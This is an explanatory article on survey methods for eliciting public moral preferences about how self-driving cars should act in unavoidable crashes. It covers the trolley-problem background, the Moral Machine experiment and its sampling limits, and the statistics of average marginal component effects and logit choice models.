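# Survey methods for eliciting moral preferences about self-driving cars, and their limits

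## What do these surveys ask, and why are they run?

Surveys on the ethics of self-driving cars ask members of the public how such a car should behave when people are in danger, especially whom it should put at risk when it cannot keep everyone safe. Researchers began running them in the mid-2010s, before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. They try to infer from the answers how much weight people give to factors such as the number of lives at stake, or which rules for vehicles the public would accept.

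In a typical question, the brakes of a self-driving car suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing the road against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent sees the two outcomes side by side and clicks on the preferable one. This example comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which reports about 40 million such decisions collected through a website. The question is a moral dilemma in the sense that every option seriously harms someone.

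### From the trolley problem to the car

The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one and a single workman is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track it takes. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the single workman. She was puzzled that most people who agree would be appalled by a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, although this also trades one life for five. Catholic writers on abortion could explain the difference by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm they may not aim at. Foot came to prefer the explanation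 that the driver must injure somebody either way and should injure as few as possible, while the judge would injure one person to aid others. She used the tram to compare moral principles and knew the case was artificial. She remarked that in real life the one man's death would hardly ever be certain, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel.

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976, and from 2001 psychologists used variants of it in experiments. Researchers applied it to cars soon after Google and others began testing automated vehicles on public roads. Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, argued that people forgive a human driver for a bad split-second reaction, but programmers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility for it. Lin answered the objection that such crashes will almost never happen by arguing that programmers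 must still instruct the car for every foreseeable situation. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, argued that someone has to decide in advance how much risk the vehicle may accept for itself and how much it may impose on the vehicles around it. In a companion paper from the same year, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall reported knowing of no published research on how an automated vehicle should crash.

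Drivers do sometimes face such choices. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes a truck driver in Ithaca, New York, who lost his brakes on a hill in 2014 and had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He drove into the café and killed a bartender. A car programmed only to avoid collisions would have no basis for making that choice, according to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. Even so, "very few" philosophers still think the trolley problem is a perfect analogy for self-driving cars, according to the publisher's description of the essay collection *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*.

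The robotics website Robohub ran one of the first public polls on such a case. It used a scenario by the philosopher Jason Millar, in which a child trips and falls in front of a car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel. The car must either hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its only passenger. *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reported answers from 113 readers, 93 of them men. Asked to imagine themselves as the passenger, 64% wanted the car to go straight on and 36% wanted it to swerve. About 48% found the question easy. When asked who should decide what the car does, 44% named the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. A small group of robotics enthusiasts does not represent the public, but most later surveys also ask people to choose between two deadly outcomes.

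### Three kinds of options

An attribute is a feature that researchers vary between options. In the brake-failure example, the attributes include the ages of the people at risk, whether they are inside the car, and whether they are crossing legally. The example is also a forced choice, meaning that respondents must pick one of the listed answers and cannot abstain or reject both. Researchers can relax this constraint by adding options. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offered "Random" alongside "Swerve" and "Stay", specifically to avoid an artificial binary. When Robohub polled its readers about a crash involving motorcyclists with and without helmets, they preferred leaving the outcome to chance over an informed decision.

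To learn anything from a click, a researcher must also assume a choice set, the options from which the respondent chose. "The options" can mean several things, so the choice set may not contain only the two pictures on the screen, though that is the obvious assumption.

Offered options are the answers the survey allows, here staying and swerving. Considered options are the ones a respondent has in mind when answering. One person may wonder why the car does not sound its horn or scrape along a wall to lose speed, and then click "swerve" as the closest available answer. Another may notice the boy and hardly look at the rest. Feasible options are the manoeuvres or policies a vehicle could carry out. A real car with failed brakes might still slow down using its motor, and at high speed it might be unable to swerve under control.

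If all three are the same, a click on "swerve" is fairly easy to interpret as a preference for the passengers to die rather than the pedestrians. If they differ, the same click might express a guess that people inside a car are more likely to survive. Survey writers try to rule out such guesses by stating the outcome. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of survey questions for testing whether language models can simulate human answers, reproduces a written Moral Machine item in which staying on course "will result in the death of the pedestrians". The options include no chance of escape like the foothold in Foot's tunnel, but respondents may still imagine one, and their clicks don't show whether they did.

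### Why researchers ask about imaginary crashes

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which researchers infer from real choices such as which car a family buys, from stated preferences, which researchers infer from answers to hypothetical questions. Real choices are appealing as evidence because the chooser has to live with the result.

There were no real choices about crash behaviour to study. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, "Actual consumer choices cannot yet be recorded." They argued that anyone who wanted to settle the ethics of these vehicles before they reached the market could collect only stated preferences. The alternative was to wait until the cars were on the road with rules that nobody outside the companies had discussed.

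People now make real choices about driverless vehicles in very large numbers. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

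However, those choices reveal little about which crash rules people prefer. A choice reveals a preference for some attribute only if the options differ in that attribute and the chooser knows it. The riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained about rigid waiting times, unclear prices and the lack of help with luggage. They considered the distance to the nearest robotaxi and how soon it would arrive crucial in deciding whether to take one. Transport researchers model the decision using similar factors. In *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation* (2026), travellers choose between walking, driving their own car, public transit and a shared ride, and the appeal of each depends on a general liking for it plus the time spent travelling, waiting, and getting to and from the vehicle. Fitting such a model to every Waymo ride in California could show how much passengers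 dislike waiting, but not whether they want the taxi to protect them at a pedestrian's expense, because passengers cannot pick a taxi by its crash rule. An informative comparison would need two otherwise similar services with different, published rules, and even that would leave out the preferences of pedestrians, who do not choose the taxi that might hit them.

### The social dilemma

The best-known early study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), used stated preferences to compare the cars people approve of with the cars they would buy. It consisted of six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 1,928 participants in total. The researchers recruited US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Each survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians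 were on the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of participants who got it wrong, typically about 10%.

The first two studies measured moral judgments. In study one (182 participants), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The same people then rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would program cars this way, with 67% expecting it and a median rating of 70. Study two (451 participants) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. It was strong when the sacrifice saved five or more, and it reached the level found in study one.

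These are clear majorities, but the rating scale limited what people could express. It ran between two principles, so respondents who thought the car should keep to its lane or leave the matter to chance could not record that view.

Study three (259 participants) brought in the respondents' own interests by asking them to imagine themselves in the car, alone or with a co-worker or a family member. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when a family member was in the car with them, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66. Participants also rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and their relative to minimise casualties.

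Study four examined the same contrast with a different method. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, based on how moral each was, how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and how likely they would be to buy a car that had it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people, at no cost to the passenger, scored well on all three measures.

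Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone is tempted to free-ride instead of acting in the way that would be best overall. For example, suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the eleven. Your chance of surviving is 10 in 11 if all cars minimise casualties, but 1 in 11 if they all protect their passengers. You would therefore want everyone to have cars that minimise casualties. Yet whatever other people drive, you are safer as a passenger in a car that protects you.

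Regulation is the usual remedy for a social dilemma, so the last two studies tested whether people would accept it. In study five (376 participants), either a human driver could sacrifice themselves or an algorithm could sacrifice its passenger to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants again rated the sacrifice as moral, with a median of 70, and were more willing to have the law enforce it on algorithms than on human drivers. Average support for enforcement was still below the midpoint in every version, and was highest when an algorithm saved ten people (confidence interval 33 to 46). In study six (393 participants), the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 for a car without such regulation and 21 for a car with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if automated cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a rule that makes them unpopular could delay their adoption and so lead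 to more deaths than it prevents in dilemmas.

The gap between approving of such cars and being willing to buy one is the most robust result here, because it appeared with two quite different ways of answering. The sales forecast is weaker, because nobody in 2015 had shopped for such a car, and a buyer in a showroom may never think about the one crash that the survey described in detail. The researchers cautioned that the purchase figures reflected public feeling at the start of a new issue and might not last. They also noted that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population, and that the scenarios left out all uncertainty about who would die.

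### Ways of asking

Researchers have since tried a range of formats, which differ mainly in the answers they allow. In paired dilemmas, like the brake-failure question, respondents weigh several attributes against one another but cannot say directly that an attribute such as age should not count. Policy questions ask about a general rule rather than a particular crash. For example, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked whether programmers should make cars kill children and save elderly people, do the reverse, or treat the two equally.

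Rating scales and point allocations, as in the 2015 studies, record which side people take and how strongly. Sliders do something similar for one attribute at a time. After judging a set of crashes, visitors to the Moral Machine website could move a marker between a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment.

Virtual reality studies observe what people do instead of asking their opinion. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) put participants at the wheel of a virtual car and found that their choices were mostly consistent with minimizing harm. The crashes are still simulated, and what people do as drivers may differ from what they would want a manufacturer to program.

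Positioning tasks present risks instead of certain deaths. The respondent might see a car passing between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, and decide how far to the left or right it should drive. Moving away from the cyclist brings the car closer to the lorry, so each position divides the danger differently between the cyclist and the people in the vehicles. The respondent can choose any position across the lane, including compromises that a choice between two pictures would not offer.

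## What did the Moral Machine experiment do and find?

The largest survey of paired dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. By 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made the 39.61 million decisions that Awad and colleagues analysed. The researchers needed far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect, because they wanted to weigh nine attributes against one another and compare countries. They therefore designed the site as a game that people could share online, and eventually offered it in ten languages.

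### One session

A session consists of 13 dilemmas like the brake-failure example. In each one, the visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing one of two pictures. There is no time pressure, as Scientific American noted, and visitors can click a button to read a description of the victims. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types, including children, elderly people, pregnant women, doctors, athletes, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

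Of the 13 dilemmas, one is completely random and the other 12 are split evenly among six attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement how the software composes the groups. In a gender dilemma, a female doctor in one group is matched with a male doctor in the other, and a girl with a boy. In an age dilemma, each character is matched with someone older or younger of the same gender, so a boy might be matched with a man or an elderly man. In a number dilemma, both groups contain the same characters, but one group has extra members. The software also randomly varies three other attributes in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car or both are on foot, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

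These rules allow 25,594,686 dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones. For age, there are six possible pairs of a younger and an older character, and a dilemma contains one to five such pairs, which allows 461 combinations. The total for all six attributes is 1,421,927 combinations. Each of these has 18 versions, because there are two ways to assign the groups to staying and swerving, three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and three legal situations (legal crossing, illegal crossing or no signal).

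Number dilemmas make up over 80% of this total. In these dilemmas, everyone in the smaller group has an exact counterpart in the larger one, so they can't show whether visitors would still save the larger group if it meant giving up someone younger, fitter or of higher status. Only random dilemmas could include a choice between two children and three elderly people.

### The nine preferences

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes. In this experiment, the AMCE is the difference between two groups' chances of being spared, and for age it was 0.49. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two chances add up to 1, and visitors therefore spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The figure does not mean that 49% of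 people favour the young. It would be the same if three quarters of visitors always spared the younger group and the rest never did, or if every visitor spared the younger group three times out of four.

The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest worldwide. The ranges show roughly where the estimates for individual countries lie in the plots that Awad and colleagues published.

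| Whom or what visitors favoured | Approximate range of national estimates |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger characters over older ones | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit characters over large ones | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 |
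| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.1 |

The researchers identified the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young as possible building blocks for machine ethics. The weakest preference, for staying on course, had a worldwide AMCE of 0.06, or a split of about 53% to 47%. In the accepted manuscript, though not in the journal version, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for staying on course and for sparing pedestrians seemed too weak to matter fully in policy debates. That conclusion may be too quick, because a nearly even split can also come from two large groups with firm, opposing views. Whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians is also central to the social dilemma.

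The ranking depends partly on which groups the software paired. In the dilemmas behind these results, young characters always faced older ones and women always faced men. The site later added some dilemmas in which the two groups were alike, such as two groups of similar age, but Awad and colleagues left them out of the main results to keep the interpretation consistent. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the other three. The effect of age would then fall to about 0.25, probably below that of legal crossing. Because the ranking can change while people's values stay the same, the direction of a preference is more reliable than its exact place in the ranking.

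A separate analysis used the completely random dilemmas to compare individual characters, each appearing alone on its side. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult man or woman, and 0.16 lower for a cat. Babies, girls, boys and pregnant women were the most likely to be spared. Criminals, who could be drawn carrying a bag of stolen money, were less likely to be spared than dogs.

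### Differences between groups of respondents

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues used the answers of 492,921 people to compare groups that differed in age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. For politics, they compared the most conservative quarter of respondents with the most progressive quarter. In every comparison, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

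The researchers also considered all six characteristics together, found that none shifted any preference by more than 0.1, and concluded that these differences were "not essential information for policymakers". The article gives the effect of being male on sparing women as 0.06%, but the analysis predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 would normally mean six percentage points. Six points is small compared with the preference for the young but sizeable compared with the weakest preferences in the table.

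*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the same human data as a benchmark for language models. It also found that no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. The groups differed most by age and gender, and politics made little difference. But when GPT-4o was told to answer as a progressive person, it reversed its usual preference for people of higher status. Using that model to simulate a type of respondent would therefore have misrepresented how such respondents answer.

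Groups can have similar average preferences even when many people within each group disagree. The preference for sparing younger people was one of the three strongest, yet about a quarter of decisions spared older people instead.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, estimating the nine preferences separately for each. They rescaled the estimates so that each preference varied equally between countries, then calculated how far apart the countries were across all nine. A clustering algorithm started with each country as its own group and repeatedly made the merger that added the least variation within groups. The mergers form a tree with three main branches.

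The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. Preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The Western cluster had a stronger preference for staying on course. The preference for sparing pedestrians was about the same in all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

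These contrasts are relative and easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its benchmarks from the project's website, which scores countries from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing more people, the scores are 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's score means that it came last among the 117 countries ranked, not that its visitors were indifferent to the number of deaths. Even the lowest national estimates for this preference are around 0.4, which means that visitors spared the larger group about 70% of the time.

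The three clusters are also one of several ways to divide the tree. Awad and colleagues also divided it into nine clusters and compared these with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on surveys of people's values. When they matched each cluster to a different cultural group, the best match put 54% of countries in the same group as the map. That is much better than random grouping, but some countries were grouped oddly, such as Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Brazil with Poland and Russia.

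Awad and colleagues then looked for features of countries that correlate with these preferences. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences differed (0.49). In more individualistic countries, respondents had stronger preferences for saving more people (0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). The researchers suggested that collectivistic cultures place more emphasis on respect for older people.

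Respondents were less willing to spare people crossing illegally in countries with a stronger rule of law (0.30) and in richer countries (0.34). An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law went with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in sparing those who cross legally. Preferences for sparing higher-status characters were stronger in countries with more economic inequality (0.41), and preferences for sparing women were stronger where women had better health and survival prospects (0.29). These are moderate associations between national averages, and Awad and colleagues did not claim to know their causes.

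### Who answered, and what the scenarios left out

The sample was self-selected, since anyone could visit the site and nobody was invited at random. About 70% of the respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. According to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, the study also highlights a diversity problem in the tech industry, which leaves out the views of people in the developing world. The worldwide averages also give more weight to countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany.

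Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their data should not be "the final word on societal preferences", but offered several defences of the sample. One was that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and testing nine attributes in each would be nearly impossible. This is a good reason to run the study as they did, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

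They also argued that their visitors resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who were likely to use driverless cars first. Such people are a reasonable group to survey for predicting early sales, but a poor substitute for the public on the question of whom a car should hit. The people at risk include pedestrians who are older or poorer than the typical visitor and may never ride in such a car.

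Another defence was that the answers fit known cultural groups and economic indicators, which would be unlikely if they were mostly noise. But a biased sample can also produce patterns like these. Awad and colleagues suggest in their supplement that inequality might be linked to favouring higher-status characters because high-status people were overrepresented among respondents, especially in unequal countries. A sample could also give the right ranking of countries while overstating a preference in all of them.

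In the most direct test, the researchers sorted American respondents into combinations of age, gender, income and education, and reweighted each combination to match its share of a large US Census Bureau survey. Of 300 possible combinations, 20 had no usable respondents, but these covered less than 4% of the people in the census data. The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed little in size, and only the preference between pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably. This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main American results. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the census does not record, such as an interest in moral puzzles, and the researchers did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

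Visitors may also have clicked carelessly or for fun. The main analysis excluded only the 33,838 responses that took longer than 30 minutes. The later *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used stricter checks. Its 2,086 paid participants judged 28 Moral Machine dilemmas, including five attention checks that offered a choice between saving everyone and killing everyone. Random clicks would pull all the estimates towards zero, so they cannot explain the strong preferences. Joke answers that follow a pattern, such as always saving the cat, are harder to rule out.

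The scenarios also limit the findings, because the car always identifies the characters correctly and it is certain who will die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The data therefore do not show whether people would still favour a child if the car might have mistaken a short adult for one, or if the child had a better chance of surviving the impact. The characters were also strangers to the respondent. In the accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues added that preferences might change once real cars had killed identifiable people, and described their results as a baseline for measuring such changes.

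### Later studies

The Moral Machine website also provided the data for a related study of the original trolley problem. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, analysed responses to three scenarios in which one person's death could save five workers from a runaway vehicle. On average across countries, 81% of respondents would divert the vehicle onto a side track where it would kill one worker. When the diversion worked only because that worker's body stopped the vehicle, 72% approved, and 51% approved of pushing a large man into its path. The ranking of the three scenarios by approval was the same in all 42 countries, but the level of approval varied considerably.

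This resembles the pattern for cars, where most countries lean the same way to different degrees. It only weakly supports the original sample, though, because the volunteers came to the same website and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. The researchers thought the makeup of their sample might help explain the high approval of pushing the man. They also warned against treating the United States, China and Japan as typical of West and East. Americans were among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia.

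Better samples exist for a few countries. Bigman and Gray surveyed quasi-representative samples of 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom. Some participants answered a simplified version of the forced choice, while others could also choose equal treatment. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden and collected 12,815 decisions. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, its passengers die, and if it swerves, it kills pedestrians on the other side of the road. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians.

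The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. When everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, 78% of choices spared the pedestrians. The figure was 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and 89% when they were children. A representative sample thus confirms, at least for Sweden, the Moral Machine's findings that people give more protection to children and less to those who break traffic rules.

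The preference for sparing pedestrians looks much stronger in the Swedish survey than in the Moral Machine, but the two results are not directly comparable. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so the 78% reflects both concern for pedestrians and reluctance to swerve into people who were not in the car's way. The Moral Machine varied these two factors separately and found a weak preference for sparing pedestrians and a weak preference for staying on course.

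The Swedish respondents also did not always prefer to save more lives. Only 20% saved the larger group whenever the groups differed in size. Habla and colleagues estimated that, when nobody was at fault, the average respondent would have the car swerve into a single pedestrian only if it carried about four or more passengers. Beyond that threshold, each additional pedestrian counted about as much as each additional passenger. The threshold rose to about six passengers for a child on the road and fell to about two for a jaywalking adult.

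## How are choices turned into moral weights?

Someone who spares three children crossing legally might care about their number, their age or the law, and one choice does not show which. Researchers separate these considerations in two main ways. They can average choices over many random dilemmas to find how much each attribute matters overall, as Awad and colleagues did to obtain the nine Moral Machine preferences, or they can fit a model of how people choose, which yields weights that a vehicle could apply to dilemmas nobody has judged.

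### The average marginal component effect

*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the AMCE. Conjoint analysis is a survey method that varies many attributes at once and estimates how much each one affects people's choices. Market researchers have used it since the 1970s, and Hainmueller and colleagues adapted it for political science. In one of their experiments, 311 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, such as religion, income and age. The attributes could be combined into 186,624 different candidates, but the respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. That is enough to estimate the average effect of a single attribute, though far too few to estimate how voters would decide between any two particular candidates.

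For cars, let an option be a group of people whom the car could spare. The AMCE of "young" compared with "old" is then:

AMCE = sum over all r and o of p(r, o) × [P(young, r, o) − P(old, r, o)]

Here r is the group's other attributes, such as its size, and o is a full description of the opposing group. P(young, r, o) is the share of respondents who would spare a young group with attributes r rather than o, and P(old, r, o) is the share who would spare an otherwise identical old group. The weight p(r, o) is how often that combination of r and o occurs. The result is the average change, over all combinations, in a group's chance of being spared when its age changes and everything else, including the opposing group, stays the same.

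Nobody can observe the same person answering both versions of a question for the first time, so researchers compare answers to randomly assigned versions. If a computer assigns ages at random, young and old groups will on average have the same other attributes and be compared against the same kinds of groups. Researchers can then estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of being young rather than old by subtracting the share of old groups that respondents spared from the share of young groups that they spared.

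This shortcut relies on three assumptions. Earlier pairs must not influence how respondents judge later ones. The side on which an option appears must not affect their choices. And the software must assign attributes at random, with every combination included in the average having some chance of appearing. Researchers can partly test these assumptions, for example by comparing answers to early and late questions.

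In the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues randomly switched the left and right pictures and showed a short animation between dilemmas to help visitors clear their minds. Earlier questions could still influence later answers, because each session ended with a summary comparing the visitor's choices with other people's, and visitors could then play again. Someone who has just learned that they spare the elderly unusually often may answer differently the next time.

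A strength of the AMCE is that it needs no theory of how people decide. If its assumptions hold, the estimate is unbiased whether respondents weigh everything carefully or follow a crude rule of thumb. But it depends on the weights p(r, o), which the survey's designer or analyst chooses. Hainmueller and colleagues suggested treating all combinations as equally likely by default, and warned that researchers could exaggerate an effect by giving more weight to combinations that favour it. In *Discussion*, a set of conference slides, Imai (2020) warned against using the equal-weight default without justification.

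### Why it is not a majority vote

A positive AMCE for the young does not necessarily mean that most people would rather spare the young. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can be positive even when most people prefer the opposite.

Suppose each group is either young or old, and either large or small. A computer draws the two groups in each pair independently, with all four types equally likely, and respondents toss a coin if the groups are identical. Sixty percent of respondents put number first. They spare the larger group and, if the sizes are equal, the older one. The other 40% put age first. They spare the younger group and, if the ages are equal, the larger one. The table shows how often each kind of respondent would spare each type of group when it is paired with a random group.

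| Group | Number-first respondents (60%) | Age-first respondents (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large and young | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Large and old | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Small and young | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Small and old | 0.375 | 0.125 |

For example, number-first respondents prefer a large, old group to the three other types and toss a coin when both groups are large and old, so they spare a large, old group with probability (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. On average, they spare young groups with probability 0.375 and old groups with probability 0.625, so their AMCE for "young" is −0.25. Age-first respondents spare young groups with probability 0.75 and old groups with probability 0.25, so their AMCE is +0.5. The pooled AMCE is 0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.05, which means that young groups are spared slightly more often overall, although 60% of respondents would spare the old if everything else were equal.

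This happens because the AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how often it decides their choice. Number-first respondents use age only to break ties, so their preference for the old affects few of their answers, while age-first respondents choose by age whenever the ages differ. Abramson and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Three voters care most about party and prefer men within each party, while two care most about gender and prefer women. The AMCE for men is −1/15, even though a majority would choose a man over a woman from the same party.

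The result also depends on the mix of group sizes in the survey. If 90% of the groups were large, instead of 50%, the two groups in a pair would usually be the same size, and number-first respondents would decide by age more often. The pooled AMCE for the same people would then be about −0.05, which favours the old.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, together with Kirk Bansak, defended the AMCE. As Imai summarises their reply, it measures the average change in a candidate's share of the vote, which is meaningful whether or not it matches the majority's preference. There is also a good reason to account for the strength of preferences. Almost everyone might prefer to spare a pedestrian who was watching the road over one who was looking at a phone, but ignore this difference whenever one group is larger. Counting how many people hold each preference would make phone use look like one of the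 most important attributes, but its AMCE would be close to zero, which better reflects its influence on decisions.

When all types of option are equally likely, the AMCE combines preferences the same way as the Borda count, a voting method in which voters give each option a point for every option they rank below it. Economists disagree about whether collective decisions should be made this way. Kenneth Arrow's condition for voting rules requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two, which excludes the Borda count. Maskin (2022) argued that this condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly people feel. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a modified version of the condition together with some other standard requirements.

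Imai concluded that both sides of the AMCE dispute have the mathematics right and disagree only about which quantity is more useful. Which one is more useful depends on the question. The vote-share interpretation suits elections, but a crash dilemma is not an election. A regulator who wants to know whether most people would accept a rule that favours the young needs to know how many people are on each side. The AMCE does not provide this number, and estimating it from conjoint data requires a model of people's preferences, since each respondent answers only a few questions.

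### How much this affects the Moral Machine

The example above overstates the problem for the Moral Machine's age result. The two groups in the site's age dilemmas are the same size, so a preference for larger groups cannot override a preference about age. The number-first respondents would always spare the old, and the age-first respondents would always spare the young. The young would therefore survive 40% of the time and the old 60%, giving an AMCE of −0.2, in line with the majority's preference.

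However, choices between the young and the old also depend on the three attributes that vary in every dilemma. Suppose that 60% of visitors obey the crossing signal when there is one and otherwise spare the older group, while 40% always spare the younger group. If two thirds of the dilemmas have a signal, and obeying it spares the young in half of those, the signal-followers spare the young in a third of all dilemmas. Overall, the young survive 60% of the time and the AMCE is +0.2, although most visitors would again spare the old if everything else were equal.

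This almost certainly does not explain the actual figure of 0.49. People who would spare the old, other things equal, can spare the young in at most half of the age dilemmas, because every dilemma in which some other attribute favours the young has an equally likely mirror image in which it favours the old. Visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time. Even if everyone else always spared the young, people who lean towards the old could have made at most 51% of the decisions. They would reach that limit only if their preference about age made no difference to any of their answers.

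The weaker results are much less informative about what most visitors prefer. Visitors kept the car on course in about 53% of decisions, but by the same arithmetic, up to 94% of them could lean slightly towards swerving if the other 6% always chose to stay on course. That case is extreme, but it shows that a small AMCE does not imply that a small majority holds the preference.

### Fitting a model of choice

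An AMCE also does not show the rate at which people would trade one consideration for another. For example, the AMCE for age does not show how many elderly people would outweigh one child, or whether a 10% risk of killing a child is worse than a 30% risk of killing an adult. Programming a car would require answers to questions like these, and so would predicting how people would judge a new dilemma.

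Researchers therefore often assume that each option has a utility, a number that represents how good the respondent thinks it is. In a logit choice model, the chance of choosing an option c is:

P(c) = exp(b × U(c)) / sum of exp(b × U(c′)) over all options c′ in the choice set

U(c) is the option's utility, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one. The parameter b describes how closely choices follow utility. People choose at random when b is zero and almost always choose the option with the highest utility when b is very large. Utility is usually a weighted sum of attributes, and researchers look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

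Suppose that b is 1 and that sparing a child is worth 1.5, an adult 1 and an elderly person 0.6. The model predicts that 62% of choices would spare one child rather than one adult. It also predicts that 57% would spare three elderly people, worth 1.8 together, rather than one child. This combination never appears in the Moral Machine's age dilemmas. The main attraction of such models is that they extend to new cases, but this is also a risk, because the predictions assume that the values of lives add up in this way. Hainmueller and colleagues similarly noted that such models can use data efficiently but are valid only if people choose as the model assumes.

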